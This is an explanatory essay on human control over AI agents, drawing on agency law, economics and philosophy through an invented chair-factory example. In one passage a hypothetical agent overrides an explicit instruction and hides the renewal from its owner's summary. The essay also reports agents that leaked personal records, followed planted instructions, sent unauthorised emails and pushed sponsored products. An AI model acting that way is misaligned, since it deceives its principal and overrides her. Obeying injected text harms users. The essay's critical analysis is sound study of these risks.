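# Whether people stay in control when AI agents act for them

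## What it means for an AI agent to act for someone

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions towards a goal with little step-by-step direction. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) explains that a chatbot asked about the school holidays would suggest an itinerary, while an agent would also book the day camps and zoo trips. Companies already sell agents that act on the web for their users, and agents that write, test and deploy software. People use agents, as they have always used other people, because nobody can do everything alone.

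Much of the worry about control of AI concerns systems that disobey or deceive the people they work for. But people might also lose control over what happens while every agent does what its user wants, because agents make so many of the decisions or because everyone else's agents leave a person little room to choose. Some people might keep control even if most lost it. A handful of people who commanded very capable agents could perhaps act on a scale that once took the cooperation of thousands, and some of their actions could badly damage the living world. All of this depends on what it means for an agent to act for someone, a question that lawyers and economists worked on long before it could be asked about software.

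### Principal, mandate, delegation

In an invented example, a woman owns a factory that makes wooden chairs, and AI agents run it. One buys timber and varnish, one sells to shops, and one hires the forty people who still work on the floor and sets their shifts. A planning agent decides how many chairs to make and passes orders to the others. The owner reads a summary on Monday mornings and steps in when she feels like it. Her business is simpler than most real ones because, at first sight, nobody else has any claim to give the agents orders.

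She is the *principal*, the person or body on whose behalf an agent acts. Her *mandate* to each agent is the set of tasks, limits and powers she has given it. For example, the buying agent must keep the factory in timber and varnish, may sign contracts of up to a year, and may not spend more than €50,000 on one order. *Delegation* is the act of giving such a mandate. It goes beyond splitting a job into parts because, according to *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), it also includes the transfer of authority and responsibility, so that somebody has to answer for the result.

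The most careful account of this relationship is in the common law of agency, the rules that courts in English-speaking countries apply to brokers, employees, lawyers and other people who act for someone else. Under the definition in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), both sides must consent, the agent must act subject to the principal's control, and the relationship must be fiduciary, which means roughly that the agent must put the principal's interests ahead of its own when acting for her. A relationship that lacks any of these elements is not agency, according to *Defining agency and its scope* (2015) by Deborah DeMott, the law professor who served as Reporter for the Restatement.

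Control is the element of agency with the most bearing on AI. A principal can give new instructions or end the agency at any time, even if ending it breaks a contract, as DeMott notes in *Fiduciary Principles in Agency Law*. (The exceptions are narrow, such as a shareholder's proxy vote that statute allows her to make irrevocable.) The US Supreme Court relied on control in *Hollingsworth v. Perry* (2013). The sponsors of a California ballot measure against same-sex marriage wanted to defend it on appeal as agents of the state, after state officials had declined to. The majority refused, writing that the sponsors "answer to no one" and owed the people of California no fiduciary duty. They may well have wanted what the voters had voted for, but nobody could instruct them. Still, the definition calls for a *right* of control, as DeMott and Tan (2025) put it in *An Overview of Agency Doctrine*.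 A person can hold a right for years without using it, so the factory owner with her Monday summary would seem to qualify as a principal.

Similarly, the principal consents once, in advance, instead of approving each deal. That consent continues to "lurk", in DeMott's word, and can later bind her to a transaction she would by then prefer to avoid. But if the agent wants to do something that would otherwise breach its duty of loyalty, such as also acting for the seller, the principal must agree to that particular act or type of act, and the agent must first tell her the facts that would affect her judgment.

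An agent's duty of loyalty is strict, so taking a bribe breaches it even if the principal cannot show that the bribe harmed her. The agent must also make a reasonable effort to pass on facts that matter to its task, though the principal may choose not to hear some of them. In her dealings with outsiders, courts treat her as knowing what her agent knows about its work for her, which DeMott and Tan call a quintessential legal fiction. If her agents read every invoice while she reads one page a week, courts would treat her as knowing far more than she does.

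The nearest legal term for a mandate is actual authority. It includes implied authority, because no principal can write everything down. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) describes implied authority as authority to do what the agent reasonably understands the task to require. The law also protects outsiders who deal with the agent. If the owner leads a sawmill to believe that her buyer can sign for any amount, she is bound by an order above €50,000 even if she privately set that as the buyer's limit.

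In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, a theoretical paper from an AI company, Ferreira (2026) uses "mandate" to mean an authorisation that the principal can revoke, and distinguishes it from the power to switch the system off. A vendor may run an agent that acts under a customer's mandate. The factory owner can revoke her buying agent's mandate, but the firm that hosts the agent can shut it down, and so could halt her purchases without any mandate from her.

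This law applies to AI agents only by analogy. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) reports an apparent consensus that they cannot be agents at common law, although some scholars disagree. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* argues that a legal agent extends the principal's legal personality, whereas software is an instrument that extends what the principal can do. It adds that treating software as a person in law might let companies shift the blame onto it. Air Canada tried something similar after its chatbot wrongly told a customer he could have a discount, suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

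### The economists' problem

Economists use the same words more loosely. Michael Jensen and William Meckling's classic 1976 definition requires only that one person engage another to perform a service and delegate some authority to decide. It does not require that the principal control the agent or that the agent represent the principal legally. Economists are interested in how the arrangement goes wrong when the agent's motives differ from the principal's and the agent knows things the principal does not.

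Suppose the chair factory had a human buyer, and one sawmill sent him a case of wine every Christmas. The owner sees the price he paid but not the three better quotes he threw away. She can tie his pay to results, have someone check his files, or accept the loss, but each option costs her money. This is the *principal-agent problem*, and it arises only when the buyer's motives differ from the owner's. If he wanted only to get her good timber, his private knowledge of the timber trade would be what she was paying for.

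An AI agent's motives can differ from its principal's without anything like greed. Tomašev and colleagues think most current agents arguably have no hidden agenda. But a developer may reward a system for the wrong thing, or the system may find a way to score well without doing what the score was meant to measure. The principal then has much the same problem as with the buyer and his wine.

### One request, read three ways

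Even without the conflicting motive, it is unclear what a loyal agent should do. For example, the owner might tell her buying agent, "Get us cheaper timber, and don't renew with the old mill."

An agent that *obeys instructions* does exactly what her words require. It sorts the quotes by price and takes the lowest, but the wood turns out to be undried and the chairs warp.

An agent that does *what she meant* takes into account that the timber is for chairs. It looks for the cheapest dried wood of the right grade that can arrive before the current stock runs out, without her having to mention drying or dates. It also lets the old contract lapse.

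Now suppose the agent *serves her interests*, as it estimates them. It forecasts a shortage in two years and concludes that the old mill is the only supplier likely to meet her needs during it. So it renews the mill's contract, even though she told it not to, because it expects she will be glad later. It might even leave the renewal out of Monday's summary to keep her from making what it thinks would be the wrong decision.

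Agency law is close to the middle reading. An agent has actual authority when it reasonably believes, from what the principal has conveyed, that she wishes it to act as it does. DeMott describes the agent as an extension of the principal, unlike fiduciaries who act as a substitute for someone and decide what is best for her. She adds that the agent must go by the principal's wishes at the time it acts. If the agent knows that the owner decided on Tuesday to make more expensive chairs, it should order better wood on Friday, whatever she said on Monday. On DeMott's account, the duty to act loyally for the principal's benefit governs how the agent interprets instructions but does not license it to overrule them, so the duty does not support the third reading.

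Tallinn and Ngo reach a similar conclusion from an AI safety perspective in *Automating Supervision of AI Delegates*. They worry that if an agent serves a person's interests, values or ideal preferences, the person stops being the authority on what the agent should do. An AI that believed it understood a person better than they understood themselves could hide information from them or disobey them. Under the principle of deference that Tallinn and Ngo propose, people should be wary of building AIs that take actions their principals have explicitly told them not to take. The principle covers only prohibitions, since they accept that an AI should sometimes refuse to do what it is told, for instance when the order is illegal.

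Tallinn and Ngo admit that deference has a drawback. Their "aligned delegate", an AI that tries to do only what its principal intends within the tasks she has delegated, will not help her outside those tasks or stop her from making a series of bad choices. They consider this desirable. Someone who would want to be stopped may disagree, and people do misjudge their own interests. But an agent on the middle reading can still warn the owner about the timber shortage, and it should do so under the legal duty to pass on material facts. She then gets most of what the third reading offers and still makes the decision about the mill herself.

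### The faithful agent

A *faithful agent* pursues its principal's aims within its mandate and has no conflicting aims of its own. "Aims" here has the middle sense, which is what the principal means by her instructions, given her wishes when the agent acts. A faithful agent is nearly the same as Tallinn and Ngo's aligned delegate.

Faithfulness concerns what an agent tries to do, and skill is a separate assumption. A faithful buyer can still misread the market or misunderstand the factory owner. An agent must also be faithful to someone. That might be the owner or the company that built it, and the two can want different things. A faithful agent can harm other people. If the owner wants to ruin a rival, her faithful agents will help her as far as their mandate, the law and their makers' restrictions allow.

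Real agents fall well short of this. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* (Cheong, Hua and colleagues) reports several cases from a 2026 study by Shapira and colleagues. In one, agents gave away 124 emails containing Social Security numbers, bank account details and medical records after someone other than the owner said the request was urgent. In another, agents followed hostile instructions in a governance document that outsiders could edit, and then attacked other agents, removed users and sent unauthorised emails.

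All of this could happen without a bribe or any motive of the agents' own. According to Cheong and colleagues, an agent has no sure way to check who its legitimate user is, and it processes all the text it receives through the same reasoning, whether the text comes from its owner or a stranger. Even noticing the problem may not help. One agent recognised that it should consult its owner before doing what an outsider asked, but then did it without consulting them.

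An agent can also favour the business interests of the company behind it. The same paper cites a test of 23 language models by Wu and colleagues, in which most of the models recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents. Cheong and colleagues trace such failures partly to the number of parties who shape an agent's behaviour. The firm that trains the model, the firm that hosts it and the developer who builds software around it all influence that behaviour before the user types anything, and a stranger can insert instructions into a document that the agent reads. In practice, the factory owner would be only one of several parties directing her agents.

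The assumption of faithful agents is therefore generous, but it helps separate betrayal from other causes of lost control. An agent's betrayal would be enough to explain why its principal lost control. Suppose the buying agent never favours a sponsor, never takes orders from a stranger and never steps outside its mandate. If the owner still loses control of what happens to her factory, the cause must be something other than betrayal, and engineers could not restore her control just by making the agents more loyal. If she keeps control, the engineers' work on loyalty is most of what she needs. Even with faithful agents, she would still face competitors whose agents are faithful too, and she would still have to work out what she wants from a factory that she reads about once a week.

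## What it means to control an outcome

The factory owner can change her agents' instructions whenever she likes, and her factory makes good chairs at a profit. But she has little idea why the planning agent moved half the workshop onto stools last week. Whether she is in control depends on what "control" means, and people who write about AI use the word in different ways. Some mean that a person achieves what she set out to do. Others mean that somebody understands the machine and can answer for what it does. Still others mean that somebody can redirect it and turn it off. It also helps to ask what people would be missing if they lost control.

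### Setting goals and getting them

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), Chin, Chiodo and colleagues complain that people discuss loss of control at length without first defining control. They define it as the ability to "set and get" goals, meaning to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. A goal is a state of the world, or a set of such states, that someone desires. They exclude goals that would come about anyway, such as the sun rising, and goals achieved by luck, so a person who wins the lottery did not control that outcome.

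The definition deliberately does not mention any *thing* that a person controls. Chin and colleagues point out that a farmer who cannot cook will go hungry after a great harvest, even though he has plenty of power over his fields.

They call whoever sets the goals the *entity* and whatever it uses to reach them the *system*. An entity can be a person, a company or even the field of mathematics. It can also be part of its own system, as a teacher is in her classroom. The factory owner is an entity, and her system includes the agents, the forty workers and the saws. So she does not lose control just by delegating. If the buying agent reliably gets her dry timber, it has probably increased her control, since she would never have had time to phone thirty sawmills.

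On this account, the factory owner is in control only if four conditions hold. One is that she can set goals and keep resetting them. Chin and colleagues describe goals as a hierarchy, with a person's ideals at the top, followed by strategy, tactics and daily operations. When a goal fails, a person may change only the steps towards it, or may give up a goal much higher in the hierarchy. For example, someone who cannot find a job can send out more applications or decide to retire early. If nobody wants wooden chairs any more, the factory owner has to be able to switch to tables or sell the business. If she could not bring herself to do either, she would have lost some control, however obedient her agents were.

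She also needs a working *control loop*, which senses what is happening, decides how to respond, intervenes, and then senses again. The deciding part needs a good model of whatever it regulates, a requirement Chin and colleagues take from a 1970 theorem by Roger Conant and the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby. The loop doesn't need a human at every step. In the factory, the agents run a fast loop that manages timber, orders and shifts, while the owner runs a slower one to manage the agents. She reads the Monday summary, decides whether to change a mandate, and changes it if needed.

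*Requisite variety*, an idea from Ashby's work in the 1950s, is the capacity to cope with everything that might push the system off course. Suppose that twelve different things can go wrong at the factory, that the owner has four possible responses, and that any one response leads to a different result for each problem. She must use at least one response for three or more problems, so she will get at least three different results. She would need twelve responses to bring the factory back to the same good state every time. In general, *D* disturbances and *R* responses leave at least *D*/*R* outcomes.

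Real systems are more complicated, because one response often deals with several problems, and the strength and timing of responses matter as well as their number. A heater that is too weak for a blizzard lacks variety, and so does a thermostat that reads the temperature once a year. Chin and colleagues also distinguish *intrinsic* variety, what a system can do, from *effective* variety, what it will do. A heater might be strong enough for the blizzard and still leave the room cold because someone set it never to run at full power. On their account, only effective variety counts towards control.

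Finally, the goals of the system's parts must be aligned with the goals of the whole, at least where the parts' goals affect the whole. A delivery company needs its drivers to want to arrive on time, but it doesn't matter if a driver is also learning the guitar. Faithful agents would satisfy much of this condition, but they might not satisfy all of it, because the owner could give them conflicting mandates. If she tells one agent to get the lowest price per plank and another to keep stocks small, the first will buy timber in bulk, which will prevent the second from keeping stocks small.

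Alignment and variety are in tension. The owner's €50,000 limit on timber orders keeps her buying agent from placing orders she would hate, but in a shortage it might also stop the agent from buying the only load on the market if it costs €60,000. Chin and colleagues think such trade-offs are common, and that part of the higher control loop's job is to keep adjusting the balance. They conclude that nobody ever has absolute control.

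Some theorists doubt that the word "control" applies to societies at all. Watson and Brezovec argue in a 2025 paper that outsiders can only "perturb" a political system, never command it. Chin and colleagues reply that the methods the paper recommends instead, such as watching how a system works and shaping its conditions, are close to what they call control. They add that without the word, it would be hard to tell a government that can steer from one that can't. This reply seems right but incomplete, because the definition requires *reliable* success, and much of the disagreement is about whether anyone can reliably steer a society.

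A bigger weakness is that Chin and colleagues let what counts as attainable and reliable depend on the context and on whoever sets the goal. The factory owner could therefore stay in control by wanting less. If she gives up the handmade chairs she used to dream about and comes to want whatever her planning agent can easily produce, she will set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, but most people would say that something had gone wrong.

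### Responding to reasons

Another idea of control comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. Critics feared that if a weapon chose its own targets and killed civilians, nobody could properly be held responsible, so they called for "meaningful human control". The phrase was vague, but Amoroso and Tamburrini argue in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* that this "constructive ambiguity" might bridge the gap between different international positions. The phrase also shifted the debate from where automation ends and autonomy begins to how much control humans should have over weapons in general.

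Vagueness is less helpful to an engineer. Uses of the phrase "meaningful human control" had diverged so much that *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) proposed a set of principles to make them consistent again.

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven made the best-known attempt to give it a precise meaning, in 2018. They adapted a theory of free will and moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, a group that includes van den Hoven, restate the two conditions that resulted:

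- *Tracking*: the system, meaning the people and the AI together, must respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances.
- *Tracing*: it must be possible to trace the system's behaviour, capabilities and possible effects to a proper moral and technical understanding on the part of at least one person who designs or interacts with it.

They explain tracking with a thermometer. The mercury rises and falls with the temperature and does not respond to humidity, so it tracks temperature. Someone who changes jobs whenever another employer offers more money, and never for any other reason, tracks money. Tracing fails if the person supposedly in charge lacks the relevant understanding, as when the supervisor of a self-driving car does not know the traffic rules.

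Meeting these conditions takes more than setting a goal and achieving it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues describe a hiring system that would suit the chair factory. Applicants record video answers, and software scores them on traits such as creativity and conscientiousness from their facial expressions, choice of words and tone of voice. The developers trained it on current employees' interviews and performance reviews. The employer sets a pass mark and gets a list of names, but nobody tells the employer or the applicants how the software reached the scores.

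Suppose the factory owner uses this system and achieves her goal, because everyone it picks turns out to be a good carpenter. The software may still be tracking whether applicants talk like her present staff, which is no moral reason to hire anyone. She also could not tell a rejected applicant why he failed. It might be enough for tracing that a designer at the software company understood the system and what it could do to people. The factory could then be under meaningful human control even if its owner understood very little, because tracing requires someone to understand the system, but not necessarily the principal.

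Kozlovski objected to tracking in 2025 on the grounds that reasons don't fully determine what a system should do, even when it responds to all the right ones. For example, the factory owner might want cheap timber and also a supplier who will still be there next year. One mill is cheaper and the other is safer, and she has never decided how much more she would pay for the safer one. An agent that chose either mill would be responding to her reasons, but the choice would come from the agent's way of weighing them.

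A defender of tracking could point out that human deputies settle such questions every day, and that a good one asks when the choice matters. But the owner then controls the choice by answering the agent's question, since tracking alone would have allowed either mill.

### Being able to intervene

Anthony Aguirre is a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for AI to stay under human control. In *Control Inversion* (2025), he uses "meaningful human control" in yet another sense, which requires five properties: comprehensibility, goal modification, behavioural boundaries, decision override and emergency shutdown. He had described similar criteria more casually a few months earlier, in an interview for Clearer Thinking's *AI: Autonomous or Controllable? Pick One* (2025). People should be able to understand what the AI is doing and why, change its goals,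 change what it may do, say no to it, and turn it off.

All five concern the relationship between people and a machine. They don't cover whether the machine's goals match people's goals, because Aguirre separates control from alignment. In the Clearer Thinking interview, he observed that parents usually try hard to keep their children safe, but nobody thinks the children control the parents. Conversely, employees may disagree with their chief executive about nearly everything and still do what she says.

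Aguirre applies the list to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and argues that humans could not control such a system even if it were perfectly aligned with them. One of his reasons is speed, which he illustrates with a chief executive whose company runs fifty times faster than she does. The list does not depend on that argument, and people can check it against ordinary software.

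Comprehensibility is the property most open to challenge. People have long given orders to lawyers and surgeons whose reasoning they could not follow, and the common law of agency gives a principal the right to instruct her agent even if she doesn't understand the agent's work. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) treats comprehension, instruction and control as separate abilities. Comprehension means understanding how a system works and what it will do, and instruction means conveying to it what it should do. Control is the ability to keep or regain hold of a situation involving AI, especially when comprehension and instruction have failed. On that view, someone who didn't understand a machine might still have control if she could unplug it.

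Still, Aguirre has a point, because the other four properties don't much help someone who can't tell when to use them. If the factory owner does not understand why her agents are making stools, she does not know whether to say no.

### What people lose

Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes three ways people could lose power. He is writing about AI systems that seize power for themselves, and he thinks the most radical kinds of disempowerment would require extremely powerful AI, which he regards as speculative. But his definitions are also useful when AI agents faithfully serve the people they act for.

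*Domination* is being subject to someone's illegitimate power. One person has power over another if he can get her to do things she otherwise would not do. Such power is often harmless. A basketball coach tells his players when to train and where to play, with their consent and for their benefit, and this does not weaken them. Bales mostly leaves open what makes power illegitimate, but he suggests that it matters whether the holder could use it against people's interests or without responding to them. He notes that on some theories, the ability to make people do things is enough for domination, even if nobody uses it.

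*Incapacitation* is losing the ability to build a good life, which includes getting food and shelter, forming friendships and doing things that seem worthwhile. It can happen without anyone giving orders. *Disenfranchisement* happens to humanity as a whole, when humans no longer influence the decisions that shape civilisation.

A person can suffer one of these kinds of disempowerment without the others. For example, people might live very comfortably in a world where no human had any say about the future. Bales would call them disenfranchised but not incapacitated. Two of his three kinds can happen to individuals, so they draw attention to people whom the other accounts can overlook, such as the forty workers in the chair factory.

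### Four verdicts on one owner

Suppose the factory owner's agents are faithful and good at their work. She can change their goals and limits at any time, and she can switch them off. The business makes money, but she does not understand how the agents decide, and she still only reads about them on Mondays. The assessments below apply the four accounts to her position. The first three cover whether she has control, and the last covers what she has lost.

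| Account | What it looks for | The factory owner |
|---|---|---|
| Chin and colleagues | Attainable goals, the ability to reset them, and a system that reliably reaches them | In control, as long as the factory keeps reaching her goals and she notices when they need to change |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, as Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues restate them | Responsiveness to relevant moral reasons, and a person who understands the system | Doubtful. The agents respond to her reasons but perhaps not to her workers', and the person who understands them may be someone at the software company |
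| Aguirre | Comprehensibility, goal modification, boundaries, override, shutdown | Partly in control. She cannot follow the agents' reasoning, and can overrule only what she hears about in time |
| Bales | Domination, incapacitation, disenfranchisement | She has lost little, and her life may be easier. Her workers may have lost more |

The verdicts differ more if the story changes slightly. If a rival brings out a plastic chair at a third of the price and nobody buys wooden ones, the owner's agents still obey her as before, so she has every power on Aguirre's list that she had last month. But she can no longer reliably achieve her goal of selling wooden chairs at a profit. By the standard of Chin and colleagues, she has lost control of that outcome, even though nothing went wrong with the AI.

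Conversely, suppose her supplier changes the software so that she can still set goals but can no longer overrule individual purchases or stop the agents mid-task, and the factory does better than ever. She would then fail Aguirre's test badly, but Chin and colleagues could still say she was in control, at least until she needed to reset a goal quickly.

Or suppose the agents raise profits by changing the workers' shift pattern every few days, so that they sleep badly and rarely see their children. The owner got the higher profits she asked for, and she could stop the shift changes with one instruction if she knew about them. The system still fails to track reasons that plainly matter. If the workers cannot object or leave, then under Bales's categories they could also complain of domination by whoever has power over their hours. If the agents are faithful, that is arguably the owner, even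 though she has never looked at the rota.

### Control of what, and by whom

Much of the disagreement stems from the difference between *control of an AI system*, which is the ability to direct, limit and stop it, and *control over outcomes*, which is the ability to set goals, reach them reliably and change them later. Chin and colleagues argue that most of the literature on loss of control is about control of the AI system. They add that it often implies that people who lost this control would also lose control over outcomes, without always explaining how.

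Controlling a system helps people control outcomes, but they can have the first without the second. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that a person may approve a decision that she cannot properly evaluate, and that an organisation may have the authority to shut a system down but no acceptable way to keep essential services going afterwards. The factory owner could switch off all her agents. But if nobody at the factory knows which mills have dry timber or who is working tomorrow, she will run out of chairs to sell within days, even though she has full control of the agents.

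People can also lose control over outcomes without any AI gaining it. Chin and colleagues give the example of courts swamped with fake evidence that people made with AI. The judges might control every AI system in the courthouse and still be unable to find out who did what. They face more disturbances than they have responses for, which is a failure of requisite variety.

Whether a person is in control depends on the outcome in question. Chin and colleagues define a function, *f*(*g*, *s*), that returns "yes" if *g* is a plausible goal and *s* is a system that can reliably achieve it. A person is in control of a particular goal *g* if she has some system for which the answer is yes. She is in control in general if the answer is yes for every goal and system that she actually takes up. So she can control a goal without controlling every step towards it. For example, a delivery company can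 get its parcels to people on time without controlling how its drivers take each corner.

Likewise, the factory owner may control how many chairs she sells in a year but not which shops sell them. It would be odd to call this a loss if she does not care about the shops. But someone who gives up small decisions one by one may later find that a larger goal depended on them. For example, if the owner cares about being known for good furniture, it may matter a lot which shops sell her chairs.

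Control also depends on who is supposed to have it. Chin and colleagues consider individuals, coordinated groups such as companies and governments, and humanity as a whole. A gain in control for one can be a loss for another. They say a trade union increases the variety available to a company's drivers, but the company's managers may see it as a source of misalignment. If the factory's agents made it easy to replace any worker within an hour, the owner would gain control over her costs, and the forty workers would lose much of their control over their pay and hours. Asking whether "the humans" at the factory were still in control would miss both changes.

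Control is hardest to define for humanity as a whole, because humanity has no central body that sets its goals. Chin and colleagues accept that a large, loose entity can have goals that nobody ever stated, which observers infer from what it does, but they admit that this is rather subjective. It is also risky, because if people infer humanity's goals from what happens, humanity will appear to get what it wants whatever happens. Asking people what they want does not fully solve the problem. As Aguirre mentioned in the Clearer Thinking interview, there are impossibility results about combining many people's preferences into one set while meeting requirements that they would all endorse.

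By Bales's definition, humanity is disenfranchised only if humans no longer influence how civilisation develops. The definition doesn't require specifying humanity's goals, which makes it easier to apply, including to a slow loss of influence in which no AI ever seizes anything. But it sets a very low standard for human control. Bales counts the "dictatorial whims of a single human" among the kinds of human influence that disenfranchisement would rule out. So if one man ran the world through perfectly faithful agents, humanity would not be disenfranchised in this sense, even though everyone else would have no say.

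## Getting what you want without controlling it

If the factory makes good chairs at a profit and its owner likes the results, she may not see why anyone should worry about how much control she has. The argument on her side is short:

1. Control matters because it gets people what they want.
2. Faithful agents get people what they want.
3. So people who leave their decisions to faithful agents lose nothing that matters.

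Someone who accepts this can say that the owner still has control, or that she has lost some and has no reason to miss it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a commentary on the worry that humans will slowly lose influence to machines, goes further and argues that letting an aligned AI decide could increase people's "effective control of the situation". It describes humans as selfish, close-minded and incompetent, and argues that aligned AI could be much better in every respect, so refusing to let it decide could be a grave mistake.

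### Control without choosing

The idea that people can control what others decide for them has good support in philosophy. The economist Amartya Sen gave the example of an unconscious patient whose doctors withhold a treatment because they know the patient would not want it, even though they think it would improve the chances of recovery. What the patient would have chosen determines the treatment, even though the patient makes no choice. Pettit (2001), in *Capability and Freedom*, calls this indirect control, as opposed to the direct control people have when they choose for themselves. He agrees with Sen that a person can be free in either way. Sen also thought that police who prevent street crime serve the liberty of people who don't want to be mugged, even though the police exercise the control.

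By this standard, the factory owner has effective power over many things she never thinks about. If her buying agent picks dried wood because she would insist on it, she has indirect control over that choice, even if she was asleep at the time.

Pettit adds, though, that a person's preference must be the reason she gets what she wants, and it isn't enough that she keeps getting it. The people who act for her can meet this condition by following her instructions, or by guessing her wishes, knowing that she will dismiss them if they guess badly. The condition can also be met if she gives no guidance and just leaves alone an arrangement that suits her, ready to change it if it stops suiting her. Pettit calls this "virtual" control. It is a fair description of the owner's Monday mornings, provided she would notice if something went wrong and could fix it.

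### Powerful or lucky

People can also get what they want by luck. In 1980 the political philosopher Brian Barry asked whether it is better to be powerful or lucky, and a small vote shows how the two differ.

Suppose the owner sells shares in the factory to two cousins, and the three of them vote on whether to make stools. Each is equally likely to vote yes or no, independently of the others, and the majority wins. The owner's *success* is the probability that the vote goes her way. Her *decisiveness* is the probability that the result would have been different if she had voted the other way. When her vote is decisive, she always gets her way. When it isn't, the cousins have settled the matter between them, and there is an even chance that they settled it as she wanted. So:

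success = decisiveness × 1 + (1 − decisiveness) × 1/2 = 1/2 + decisiveness/2

Her vote is decisive only when the cousins disagree, which happens half the time, so her decisiveness is 1/2. Her success is 3/4, because the three of them can vote in eight equally likely ways and she loses only in the two where both cousins vote against her. If she had no vote and the cousins tossed a coin to break ties, she would still get her way half the time. Having a vote therefore raises her success only from 1/2 to 3/4.

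The formula works only if the votes are independent. Suppose instead that the cousins always vote as she does. She then wins every time, so her success is 1, but her decisiveness depends on why they agree with her, which the minutes of the meetings would not show. If they share her taste in furniture, they would have outvoted her had she changed her mind, so her decisiveness is 0. If they copy her vote, they would have changed their votes too, so her decisiveness is 1.

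Guardians can differ in the same way. Imagine two orphaned sisters, each with a guardian who controls her money. Both want to learn the cello, and both get lessons. The first guardian pays because his ward wants to learn, and he would have paid for a veterinary course if she had asked for that. The second pays because he thinks every young person should learn the cello. For years both sisters get what they want. But if both decide at eighteen that they would rather be vets, only the first will get her course, because the second's guardian will keep paying for cello lessons instead.

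Only the first guardian behaves like a faithful agent, so the premise that faithful agents get people what they want still holds. But the factory owner can't tell from good results whether her agents are faithful. She learns more by asking for something they would not otherwise have done, and if she never does, she could go for years without finding out.

### Options nobody uses

Now suppose the second sister never changes her mind. She gets her cello lessons for life and enjoys them all, so it is harder to say what she has lost.

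*Freedom of Choice* (Sen, 1987) explains that standard economics values a set of options only by the option a person picks. On this view, if the factory owner can choose among twelve varnishes and picks walnut, taking away the other eleven leaves her exactly as well off as before. This is the purest form of the premise that control matters only because it gets people what they want.

Sen thought this view fails to distinguish between separate questions: how much freedom a person has, how much that freedom adds to her well-being, and how much it should count when people judge a society or an action. Losing eleven varnishes leaves the owner with less choice, whatever it does to her well-being. Sen also noted that economists had not always thought this way. He cited the economist John Hicks, who wrote that Adam Smith and his successors treated efficiency as only a secondary argument for economic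 freedom. That doesn't prove those earlier economists right, but it means the premise needs a defence.

One defence is that unused options serve as insurance. The owner may want oak varnish next year, so she has a practical reason to keep it available. This explains much of the value of choice without treating choice as valuable in itself. It also explains why the second sister's position was risky, even if nothing went wrong.

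Pettit's argument, which he draws from Isaiah Berlin, is harder to explain away. If getting what you want were enough to make you free, a prisoner could free himself by learning to prefer jail. Pettit concludes that a person is free to choose between two things only if she would get whichever one she preferred. The same reasoning counts against the idea that the factory owner keeps control by wanting less, or by letting her agents shape her wants. A defender could reply that the contented prisoner is unfree but has lost nothing that matters. That would save the premise, but few people would accept it on reflection.

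### Depending on goodwill

Pettit thinks that even the first sister may not be free. Her guardian would pay for whatever she wanted, but perhaps only because he is in a generous mood, in which case he could stop tomorrow.

Pettit describes an oil-rich potentate who decides on a whim to look after his poor subjects. The potentate provides plenty of food, hires excellent teachers, subsidises helicopters for public travel and flies the seriously ill to the best hospitals abroad. His subjects can take or leave any of this. But they have this choice only because the potentate currently likes the idea, and nothing obliges him to continue. Pettit argues that they still lack freedom, however likely the generosity is to last.

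His reason parallels the one about the prisoner. Suppose the subjects can keep the benefits only by flattering the potentate and his family. If goodwill were enough for freedom, someone who hated flattering them could become free just by learning to enjoy it. Pettit calls this kind of dependence *domination*, and traces the idea to an old republican tradition in which a person with a master is unfree, even if the master is kind. In his account, Jeremy Bentham and William Paley helped replace this with an easier standard, by which people are free if nobody interferes with their choices, so a servant with a kindly employer counts as free.

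It is less obvious that a faithful agent dominates anyone. The potentate has a will of his own, and his subjects are safe only while he happens to favour them. A faithful agent has no aims that conflict with its owner's, so she doesn't have to placate it. If she can also dismiss it, the arrangement is very close to what Pettit counts as indirect control.

A strict republican could object that even an unused power to interfere is domination. Bales thinks very capable AI systems would plausibly dominate humans in this way if they ran crucial parts of the economy and the military. But the systems he has in mind don't care whether humans flourish. It is harder to say that a faithful agent *could* turn on its owner. Someone with a pacemaker could die if it failed, but nobody would say the pacemaker dominates him, because it cannot decide to fail. An agent does make decisions, so the comparison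 is imperfect. Still, if only a fault or sabotage could give the agent different aims, its owner is more like the pacemaker patient than the potentate's subjects, and she needs reliable equipment and a backup.

Pettit's objection applies more strongly to the people behind the agents. If the owner can't switch to another host, she depends on the goodwill of the firm that hosts her buying agent. Her forty workers may depend on her goodwill in much the same way. Pettit accepts that such dependence varies with how hard it is for others to impose their will. A long notice period or a rival host would reduce the owner's dependence, and a union might reduce her workers'. Making the agents more faithful to the firm would not help the owner, nor would making them more faithful to the owner help her workers.

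### The well-kept pet

In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarked that, if people were lucky, computers might decide to keep them as pets. In *Freedom, AI and God*, the philosopher Morgan Luck (2024) notes that Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak has welcomed the idea of being looked after like a family pet. Luck is replying to Robert Sparrow, who argues that even a friendly superintelligence would dominate people because they could not remove it from power. Sparrow borrows Pettit's test of whether people can look each other in the eye as equals, which a pet and its owner would fail.

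The comparison to a well-kept dog fits an AI that acts on its own view of a person's interests better than one that follows her wishes. The dog gets its dinner and its walks, but its owner also takes it to the vet when it doesn't want to go, because he decides what is good for it. An agent that renewed the old mill's contract for the factory owner's own good, whatever she wanted, would be treating her the same way. A faithful agent would let her refuse, even if it thought renewing was better for her.

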